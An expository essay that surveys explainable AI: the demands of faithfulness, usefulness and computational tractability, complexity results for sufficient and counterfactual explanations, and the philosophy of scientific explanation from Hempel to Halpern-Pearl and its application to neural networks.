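# Standards for explaining AI models: precision, usefulness and computational cost

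## What is an explanation of an AI model, and what is asked of it?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. The need comes from how engineers build these models. Programmers write the rules of older software. In machine learning, according to *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a survey of the philosophical literature, they specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions, and the rest comes from the data.

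A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a decision. In a deep neural network, the function is a very long series of arithmetic operations. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses the image classifier ResNet as an example. ResNet has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about 10 billion operations to label one picture, and it is small by current standards. Anyone with the model file can read every number in it and still have no idea why the model labelled a given picture "cat".

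Researchers do not agree on how to use the words "interpretable" and "explainable". Gilpin and colleagues want "explainable" to mean more than "interpretable". *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also distinguishes the two, but it uses interpretability for a model's structure and explainability for its scientific content. Beisbart and Räz use the words interchangeably, arguing that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction.

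### A small lending model

Much of the theory deals with very simple models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define a model as a function from *n* yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a lender records three such features: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether there is collateral (property the lender can seize if the loan goes unpaid), and whether there is a guarantor (a person who promises to pay if the borrower does not). The model approves the loan if

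income AND (collateral OR guarantor).

The model judges applicants on three yes-or-no features: income, collateral and a guarantor. It approves three of the eight possible applicants, including the one who has all of these. Why did the model approve this applicant?

- The applicant has an income and collateral, and anybody with those two gets the loan, guarantor or no guarantor.
- Without the income, the answer would have been no.
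- Of the four possible applicants with an income, the model approves three. Of the four without one, it approves none.

These answers are all true, but they differ. The first omits that a guarantor would have worked as well as the collateral. The second mentions neither the collateral nor the guarantor. The third is also true of an applicant who has an income but nothing else, and the model rejects that applicant.

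Barceló and colleagues make the same point with the example of a journal that lets a model accept or reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, that the model rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, or that only 1 in 20 papers that fail to cite the journal gets in. An author who plans to resubmit would want the first explanation, while someone who suspects the journal of inflating its citation count would want the third. Computer scientists have exact definitions for these kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the output, and a contrastive reason is a set of features whose change would reverse the output.

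### What an explanation covers, and what it is about

Each answer about the loan is a local explanation, because it concerns one output. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. The loan formula is a global explanation short enough to fit on the application form, whereas the equivalent for ResNet is the 50 million numbers.

The lending model is also readable, because a clerk could apply it with a pencil. A model that nobody can read needs a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training. One well-known method, LIME, makes many small variations on an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula that imitates the model near that input. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) generalises this idea by defining an explanation of a black box on some region of its inputs as a second model that approximates it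 closely there and whose complexity stays under a fixed limit. The explanation is local if the region is small and global if it covers the whole input space. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Beisbart and Räz cite, prefers building a readable model in the first place and warns that post hoc explanations of black boxes are often unreliable and can mislead.

An explanation of a model describes how the model produces its output, but it is easily mistaken for an explanation of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks trained to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on held-out images, and explanation methods showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that tell left from right. This explanation was correct,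 since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers have nothing to do with infection, but the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

Oh and Jin argue that even a very good model would not close the gap, and the lending model shows why. "Income AND (collateral OR guarantor)" gives the same answer for all eight applicants as "(income AND collateral) OR (income AND guarantor)", yet programs that follow these formulas go through different steps, so no one can tell them apart from their inputs and outputs alone. Similarly, a model could match a natural process on every input but go through different steps. Even a perfect account of the lending model therefore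 explains why the model favours people with guarantors, but not why such people repay their loans, if they do. Oh and Jin seem right to allow that explanations of models can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that evidence from outside the model supports them.

### Two standards

Philosophers of science have long debated explanation, and *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) compares their aims with those of AI researchers. Philosophers want a precise definition that covers all genuine explanations and nothing else. A critic can therefore attack a definition by finding something that satisfies it but explains nothing, or a good explanation that it excludes. Naik and Turán write that the standard in AI is lower in one way, since researchers look for useful approaches and do not claim to have characterised explanation precisely, but higher in another, because an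 algorithm has to be able to produce the explanation with a tolerable amount of computation. Philosophers do not usually reject an account of explanation because its explanations would take too long to compute.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026), which reviews the main theories, reports no consensus on a single account of scientific explanation, so philosophers have not met their own standard. This makes the lower standard in AI look sensible, since a bank that needs to answer its customers can't wait for philosophers to agree. But Naik and Turán, who propose that users specify the kind of explanation they want, do not dismiss precision. Definitions help to show what algorithms can and cannot do, because proving that something can't be computed quickly requires first defining it exactly.

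Two requirements for an explanation of a model follow from this comparison: it must be useful, and producing it must not take too much computation. Meeting both is not enough. Suppose a tool tells every approved loan applicant, "You have an excellent credit history." The tool needs almost no computation and customers like it, but the lending model has no input for credit history, so the explanation does not describe how the model made its decision.

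The philosophers' worry about admitting too much therefore carries over in some form. At a minimum, an explanation must be correct about the model, a requirement the field calls faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons. According to the same paper, researchers have turned this requirement into many formal measures that are not equivalent. Gilpin and colleagues hold that it is unethical to use a simplified description to raise people's trust when those people can't understand the limits of the simplification.

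The usefulness of an explanation can be judged only for a particular recipient and task. Beisbart and Räz report a proposal by the philosopher Carlos Zednik, in which a model's creator typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs, while a person subject to its decision is more likely to ask why it decided that way. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, or may want grounds for an appeal, and an explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

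An explanation can easily meet some of these demands and fail the rest. Gilpin and colleagues note that one can always explain a neural network completely by revealing all its operations and parameters. Such an explanation is faithful and takes little computation to produce, but it is useless to nearly everyone. The credit-history message also takes little computation and is pleasant to read, but it is false. The smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision would be both faithful and short, but finding it for a large network may require more computation than is feasible.

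### What "affordable" means

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as the usual dividing line between tractable and intractable problems. A problem is tractable, and belongs to the class P, if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any such power. Three yes-or-no features give 8 possible applicants, so a computer can try them all. With sixty features, 60² is only 3,600, but there are 2⁶⁰ possible applicants, which is more than the age of the universe in seconds.

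Many problems have solutions that are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares them to jigsaw puzzles, which may take a painstaking search to put together but can be checked at a glance. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. An example is "Can a change to at most two features reverse this decision?", since a proposed change can be checked by running the model once.

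A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Almost all specialists believe the two classes are different, though nobody has proved it. Barceló and colleagues showed that the question about reversing a decision is NP-hard for neural networks but solvable in polynomial time for decision trees.

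Some questions about explanations appear to be harder still. One example is "Is there a set of at most two features that guarantees this approval?" Answering it means determining whether there is a choice for which a condition holds in every case. Problems of this form make up the class that theorists write as Σ₂ᵖ, or Sigma-2-p. For the applicant with an income, collateral and a guarantor, the choice could be income and collateral, because the model then approves with or without a guarantor. No single feature is enough, because the model requires an income and either collateral or a guarantor.

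This takes a minute by hand with three features. But if there are sixty and someone proposes a set of ten, the other fifty can take 2⁵⁰ combinations of values, so one run of the model is no longer enough to check the proposal. For neural networks the check is itself hard, and finding the smallest set may require repeating it for a great many candidates. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst case as exponentially many checks, each NP-hard.

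### What worst-case hardness does and does not imply

These results concern the worst case. Theorists measure an algorithm by the longest time it takes on any input of a given size, so one difficult family of networks is enough to make a problem hard. If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone assumes, an NP-hardness result means that no method can be both exact and fast on every model in the class.

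A worst-case result doesn't imply that any particular model is hard to explain, and Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. It is less clear how reassuring this should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, worst-case difficulty is often a more reliable guide than average difficulty, unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about which inputs are likely. It isn't obvious what those assumptions should be for trained networks.

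A problem that is hard for a broad class of models may still be easy for a narrower one. The lending model is equivalent to a points system that gives two points for an income and one each for collateral and a guarantor, and approves applicants with at least three points. For additive models like this, finding the smallest guaranteeing set is easy. An algorithm can add features to the set, starting with those that contribute most, and stop once the total can't fall below the threshold, whatever the remaining features are. Refaeli and colleagues build on a similar result for neural networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature, where the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. Once features can interact, even in groups of a small fixed size, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again. Refaeli and colleagues make the search efficient again by restricting how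 the groups overlap, or by using a stricter definition of a guarantee.

The other option is to accept an explanation that is good enough. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, recommend this for counterfactuals, explanations that state what change to the input would have produced a different output. They say existing methods rarely find the smallest change, but the results are often useful anyway. However, they also prove that even approximate explanations can be hard to guarantee. For several common types of model with yes-or-no inputs, including neural networks with a single hidden layer, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual whose score is within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless P equals NP. A search may still find a good counterfactual, but without that guarantee.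 They conclude that some types of model are unsuitable for applications that require the exact explanation.

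## What do philosophers of science require of an explanation?

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, listed the conditions they thought every sound scientific explanation must meet. Most later philosophy of explanation is a reaction to that list. Wesley Salmon (1990) calls the paper the field's "fountainhead", though he adds that philosophers almost totally ignored it for ten years. Critics then found cases that the conditions wrongly admit or exclude, others revised the conditions, and critics looked for counterexamples to the revised versions.

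### Explanation by laws

When someone dips a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim explain that the heat reaches the glass first, and the glass expands, leaving more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms too, and because it expands much more than glass does, it rises.

They treat this explanation as a logical deduction. Some of its premises state particular facts, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. Others state general laws, such as the laws of thermal expansion. Together the premises make up the *explanans*, and the sentence describing what happened is the *explanandum*. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

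1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The explanans is true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological or covering-law model. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong evidence instead of truth, but an explanation could then stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

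Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the outcome is already known. On their view, an explanation is fully adequate only if somebody with the same information could have predicted the event. They count as incomplete the everyday explanation that a car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

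The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, and Salmon retells it in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole on level ground casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's position and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow well. But the same law also lets us deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. That deduction meets all four conditions, yet hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

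Requiring the explaining facts to come before the event they explain would not fix the model. It would rule out another of the cases Salmon lists, in which an astronomer deduces a lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon after it. But the pole and its shadow exist at the same time, and a barometer's fall comes before the storm but doesn't explain it. Hempel considered the requirement and declined to add it.

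Bromberger proposed his own repair, in which a why-question asks about a departure from some general rule, and a correct answer cites the exception in a true law of the form "no A is B unless C". For example, given the strength of gravity, no simple pendulum swings with a certain period unless its string has a certain length. But a pendulum can have a string of that length without swinging with that period, because it may be hanging still. The proposal therefore gives the right result, that the length explains the period but the period doesn't explain the length. According to Salmon, however, Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the proposal fails even for the kinds of explanation Bromberger had in mind.

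Salmon's most famous example shows a different problem, irrelevance. John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so it follows validly from a true generalisation that Jones does not become pregnant. The pills are irrelevant, because Jones wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. The four conditions allow irrelevant premises like this, as long as the deduction uses them.

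The conditions also exclude too much. Kitcher (1989) singles out two kinds of case. The first is the narratives of historians and evolutionary biologists, which seem to explain events though nobody can turn them into deductions from laws. The second is explanations of very unlikely events. For example, a mayor develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and few of them do, so the infection seems to explain the mayor's disease even though no doctor could have predicted it.

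### Causes, unification, interventions and mechanisms

Salmon first answered that a factor explains an event only if it changes the event's probability. This rules out birth control pills as an explanation of why a man doesn't become pregnant, because they don't change his chance of pregnancy. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm, but it makes no further difference to that probability once the air pressure is known. Salmon used another condition to exclude such cases.

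Salmon later decided that causes explain events and that statistics are only evidence of those causes. In his 1984 account, explaining an event means placing it in a network of causal processes and their interactions. A causal process can carry a mark. If someone scratches a moving car, the scratch travels with it. A rock beside the road may distort the car's shadow as it passes, but the distortion does not travel on with the shadow, so the shadow is not a causal process. Light that grazes the top of a flagpole and strikes the ground is a causal process, but no such process runs from the shadow to the height of the pole.

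But a network of processes contains many details that don't explain the outcome. Suppose a billiard player chalks the cue and hits the white ball, which knocks the black ball into a pocket. The white ball carries both its momentum and a smudge of blue chalk to the collision. Both travel along the same process, but only the momentum explains why the black ball went in. Christopher Hitchcock's *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) argues for this kind of reason that Salmon's network doesn't contain enough information to identify what is relevant. This is a problem for Salmon because he had turned to causes partly to get rid of irrelevant premises like the pills.

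The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, had objected that an earlier version of the account leaves out good explanations. For example, physicists used the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid to work out how many molecules are in a mole of gas. They also used electrolysis to work out how many electron charges it takes to deposit a mole of certain metals. The two numbers are equal, and atomic theory explains why. But no causal process connects the two experiments, and no earlier event caused their results to agree.

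Kitcher judged an explanation by its place in a whole body of knowledge. Scientists reuse the same patterns of argument, as when they calculate the motions of planets, tides and cannonballs from the forces on them. On Kitcher's account, an argument explains if it belongs to the collection that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. People already derive an object's height from how it was built or how it grew, and this pattern also works for objects that cast no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding conclusions. The account also rules out the pills as an explanation of why Jones doesn't become pregnant, since "men don't become pregnant" covers him and all other men.

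The eclipse is harder for Kitcher because Newton's laws let us derive earlier positions from later ones as well as later from earlier, and the backward pattern of argument covers as much as the usual one. The philosopher Eric Barnes made this objection in 1992. Kitcher did not think the direction of causation could settle such cases independently, because he held that facts about causes depend on which arguments unify best. Many philosophers think this gets the dependence backwards. A flagpole would presumably still cast its shadow, and not the reverse, however people organised their arguments.

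James Woodward, whose main book on the subject appeared in 2003, requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. He tests this with interventions, which are changes to a factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by banking up the ground doesn't change the height of the pole. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't cause a storm, and taking away Jones's birth control pills doesn't make him pregnant. The same test handles all three cases, which is probably the best result that any of these accounts achieves.

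Woodward's definition relies on the idea of one thing affecting another, so it can't define causation in non-causal terms, as Woodward accepts. A more serious limit is that some explanations may not be causal. Marc Lange gives the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and no intervention could make it divisible. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, concede that if there are non-causal answers to why-questions, a better theory of causation gives us only part of a theory of explanation.

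In biology and neuroscience, explanations often describe mechanisms. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that a mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly produce some change. An explanation of how the heart moves blood describes its chambers and valves, what each does, and in what order, whereas a law relating heartbeat to blood flow would leave these details out.

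But the heart also makes a thumping noise, and some of its parts have little to do with pumping. To decide which parts belong to the mechanism, Craver checks whether changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and whether changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. This is largely Woodward's test again. Other explanations work because they ignore the mechanism. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. When one sex is scarce, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren, so the imbalance corrects itself. The explanation holds however a given population reached that balance, and describing the process in detail would add little.

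### Explanations as answers to questions

Van Fraassen thinks that an explanation answers a question somebody asked, so no relation between a theory and the facts is enough to make one. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal car crash, a physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. These answers cannot simply be combined into a longer one, because the planner takes the state of the car as given and asks what a clearer view would have changed, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given.

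In van Fraassen's theory a why-question is a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

- P, the topic, is the statement that the question is about.
- X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that includes P.
- R, the relevance relation, determines what kind of thing counts as a reason.

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" has one topic but several possible contrast classes. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve, but a poor answer to why he didn't eat a pear instead. The relevance relation can also vary. A father who asks why the porch light is on normally wants to hear something like "we're expecting company". If he and his son are rewiring the house, he may want to know which switch is closed.

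A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where X is a set of alternatives that includes P. The answer is correct if P and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A bears the relevance relation R to ⟨P, X⟩. The word "because" adds only that A is relevant in this sense.

The theory also covers questions that people are right to reject. Let K be the background theory and information that the speakers accept. A question arises only if K implies that P is true and the other alternatives are false, and K does not imply that every relevant A is false. This lets van Fraassen deal with two questions about the mayor that have the same topic but different contrast classes. If his mother asks why he, of all her sons, has paresis, the answer is his untreated syphilis. If someone asks why he alone has paresis among the members of his country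 club, who have all had untreated syphilis, there is no answer.

Van Fraassen then evaluates answers by how probable A is, how far it favours P over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers, though he is less confident about this part of his account. A can favour P even while making it less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives, and ten of them, including P, have a probability of 0.099 each. Given A, P has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others has about 0.001. P is less probable than before, but it is now much more probable than any other alternative, instead of being tied with nine of them.

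Van Fraassen argues that changing the context can reverse the direction of explanation in the flagpole case. In his example, a man has built a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace, so where the shadow has to fall explains the tower's height. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the causes still run in the usual direction. The builder's wish for a shadow explains the tower, and the tower explains the shadow.

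### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987) object that the definition puts no restriction on R. For example, R could relate the fact that Paris is in France to the fact that copper conducts electricity, with some suitable contrast class, and relate nothing else. The location of Paris would then be the only thing that explains why copper conducts electricity. The same construction works for any two true statements.

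Kitcher and Salmon use the example of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class is the other days of that year, and the relevance relation R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets is then a relevant answer, and astrological theory may imply the right date. Kitcher and Salmon think that anyone who accepts twentieth-century science should reject the question, and that van Fraassen has no way to reject it.

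Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen does, and credit Alan Richardson with having shown this the year before. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context selects only among scientifically relevant factors. Accepted science recognizes no relation of astral influence, so the question is rejected before its answers are considered. Kitcher and Salmon quote this passage from van Fraassen, but Lloyd and Anderson argue that they mistake a rule about which questions to accept for a rule about judging answers. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

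This seems to be right as a reading of van Fraassen, but it is less clear how much of his account it saves. He states the restriction in his prose but doesn't build it into the triple, so he has to rely on the phrase "scientifically relevant" to rule out bad explanations, where Hempel relied on laws and Salmon on causes. Kitcher and Salmon present this as a dilemma. If R is unrestricted, anything can count as an explanation, but if R is restricted, van Fraassen has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which his empiricism denies.

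Lloyd and Anderson answer that accepted theories list some relations as objective, and that scientists have no other way of finding out which relations are. They also accept that a person with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence ought not to reject the question about Kennedy, which Kitcher and Salmon would dislike. This is a plausible description of how people ask for and give explanations. But Kitcher and Salmon wanted to know what makes an explanation correct, and under this theory that depends on whatever science people happen to accept. This matters less to someone designing a tool to answer particular users, and Naik and Turán's idea of letting users specify R comes from van Fraassen.

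### Halpern and Pearl: a definition exact enough to compute with

None of the accounts so far is exact enough for anyone to prove how long it takes to check an explanation. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl came much closer with a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of one particular event, which they published in 2001 and updated in 2005. Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

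Halpern describes a situation with variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the values of some variables, and he calls these values a context. Each remaining variable has an equation that computes it from other variables. The equations contain no loops, so the context determines the value of every variable. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

The standard legal test for a cause is whether the event would have happened but for it. This test fails when there is a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test, though it plainly broke the bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore apply the but-for test under a *contingency*, in which they fix some other variables by hand. In every version, setting the variables X to the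 values x causes an event E if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and E both actually happened.
- **AC2.** Under some permitted contingency, changing X would have prevented E.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

AC3 rules out "she dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed" as the cause of a fire. The versions differ in which contingencies AC2 permits.

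In the original version, a contingency may set other variables to values they didn't actually have. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks when Suzy throws and survives when she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. The same argument would make Billy's throw a cause, so Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits, and a second half of AC2. The second half requires that, with X at its actual value, E still happens under the contingency, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. Suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, so when that variable is reset to "no hit", the bottle survives and Billy's throw isn't a cause.

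Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the original definition in 2003. A prisoner can die in two ways: B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or C fires a gun that he loaded himself. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because it would have made the difference if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version requires that the effect still happen when only some of the contingency's changes are made. If only C's action is changed, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

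More counterexamples followed. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has decided against the murder and never added the poison. Most people would not say that the antidote caused the victim to survive, but it is a cause under both the original and the updated definitions, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Elections give odder results. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, B's voters become causes, because if eight of A's voters had switched to the third candidate, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8, and one more switch from B to the third candidate would have produced a tie.

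Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causation than the equations, and added a ranking of how normal different situations are. In 2015 he found a simpler repair that removes many of the problems by itself. A contingency may now hold variables only at the values they *actually had*. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. But whichever actual facts we hold fixed, Billy's throw still doesn't matter, and neither does A's loading of the gun, the antidote on its own, or the votes for B. The second half of AC2 now follows automatically, so Halpern drops it.

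The new version has drawbacks. If lightning and a dropped match would each be enough to burn down a forest, and both occur, only the two together count as a cause. Each is "part of a cause", which Halpern thinks is often what people mean by "cause". If the assassin adds poison only *because* the bodyguard has added the antidote, the antidote still counts as a cause of survival under all three versions, so the definition needs the ranking by normality again.

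Results can also depend on the choice of variables. In one example, an engineer switches a train to the right-hand track, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Under the 2015 definition, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if the model's variables represent whether each track is blocked. The flip is a cause if they instead represent which track the train took, because one can then hold fixed that the train did not go left, unflip the switch, and leave the train with no track to take. Halpern again appeals to normality here.

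This precision allowed theorists to work out how hard it is to decide whether something is a cause. The table splits the question into AC2, which asks for a suitable contingency, and AC3, which asks whether the cause is minimal. The class co-NP swaps the roles of *yes* and *no* in NP, so it consists of questions for which every *no* has a short proof. Π₂ᵖ is related to Σ₂ᵖ in the same way. A problem in one of the D classes combines a question from one class with a question from its counterpart. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

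| Definition | Checking AC2 | Checking AC3 | Deciding whether X = x is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Σ₂ᵖ | nothing to check | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP | co-NP | D₁ᵖ-complete |

The first two versions require finding a contingency and then showing that E still holds whichever variables are set back to their original values, which makes the question Σ₂ᵖ in form. Under the original definition a cause is always a single variable, so minimality needs no separate check. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl thought this was also true of the second version, but Halpern later showed that it wasn't, and the minimality check adds the Π₂ᵖ part. In the modified version it is enough to guess which variables to hold fixed and run the equations once.

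Halpern proved that the modified question is NP-complete even for a single variable. The proof takes any logical formula over n on-off variables and builds a model in which each variable copies a master switch. A lamp lights if the master switch is on and the formula is true. Everything starts off, and the question is whether the master switch being off is a cause of the lamp being off. Turning the switch on turns on every variable except those held at "off", their actual value. The switch being off is therefore a cause exactly when some pattern of on and off makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

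Halpern and Pearl define *explanation* using their definition of cause and what the listener knows. X = x explains E if E happens in every context the listener considers possible, X = x meets AC1 and AC2 in each of those contexts where it holds, no smaller part of X = x meets that second condition, and the listener does not already know whether X = x is true. Someone who sees a burnt forest and can't tell whether there was lightning, a match or both can learn something from "there was lightning". For someone who watched the storm, the lightning is still a cause but not an explanation. Van Fraassen's background knowledge K has a similar role, but Halpern and Pearl have no counterpart to his free choice of R, because the equations determine what is relevant.

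### What the search achieved

Philosophers still disagree about what an explanation requires. Overton (2012), in *Explanation in Science*, describes a "striking diversity of seemingly incompatible accounts". Salmon nevertheless thinks that the field has made progress, and the counterexamples support him, because philosophers know much better than they did in 1948 what doesn't count as an explanation. Anyone who now proposes a theory of explanation has to do more than derive facts from laws. The theory has to show why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, and why birth control pills don't explain a man's failure to get pregnant, even if he takes them.

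Halpern's change to his definition dealt with the antidote and election examples, and it also made the definition shorter and easier to check. Getting closer to people's judgements therefore did not require more computation. Halpern does not claim to have found the right definition, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. He thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

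## Do the philosophers' accounts apply to machine-learning models?

Philosophers built their theories of explanation around thermometers, flagpoles and billiard balls. They now disagree about whether the same theories cover neural networks.

### Four theories and a mammogram network

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the existing theories already do. Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and when a hospital tried it out, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. Erasmus and his co-authors sketch four explanations of it:

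- By laws, following Hempel and Oppenheim. List the network's architecture, all its weights (the learned numbers) and the pixel values of one image. Add the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, and the classification follows by deduction.
- By statistics, following a later model of Hempel's in which laws only make an outcome probable. The training procedure and the training images explain why the network is usually right.
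- By causal processes, following Salmon. Signals travel from node to node and interact.
- By mechanisms. The nodes and layers are the entities, and signalling is their activity.

The deduction from laws would involve millions of numbers, but Erasmus and colleagues don't think this matters. If an outcome follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when somebody replaces the law with a hundred more detailed laws that together imply it. The new explanation is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. On this view, the trade-off that people often see between a model's accuracy and its explainability is really between accuracy and understanding. They call turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand "interpretation".

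Erasmus and his co-authors accept that their account counts many bad explanations as explanations. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, disagrees, and holds that the complete history of an output is not an explanation because nobody can take it in. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", since both sides agree that people learn little from a list of weights. But the definition would matter if a rule required hospitals to explain their decisions, because under Erasmus and his co-authors' account a hospital could comply by handing over the weights.

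The philosopher Andrés Páez rejects all four explanations. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he calls the claim that networks are explainable "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. If an explanation must be a true account that somebody can give, Páez denies that one is always available.

A hospital that has a network's model file can read the weights in its hidden layers. Páez says that nobody can verify those weights, because many different settings would predict equally well. This argument is weak, because it shows only that nobody can work out the weights from the data alone.

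Other arguments are better. Hempel required laws to be general, and a description of one trained network is a long list of particular facts about its weights. The network's formula is general in the sense that it gives an answer for every possible image, but it holds only for that network. Hempel also used statistical explanation to explain particular events, whereas Erasmus and his co-authors use it to explain why the network is accurate overall. Knowing that a cat detector is reliable doesn't explain how it came to label a particular picture "cat". Páez also points out that all four theories explain single events, so they can't provide a global explanation of a model.

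Räz adds that fitting Hempel and Oppenheim's model does not count in an explanation's favor, because some poor explanations also fit it, such as deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez proposes dropping the word "explanation" and aiming for understanding instead. On this account, people understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for example to predict what it will do, repair it or game it. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines understanding by what people can do. Researchers can test abilities, which is an advantage over arguing about definitions.

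### Causes or calculations?

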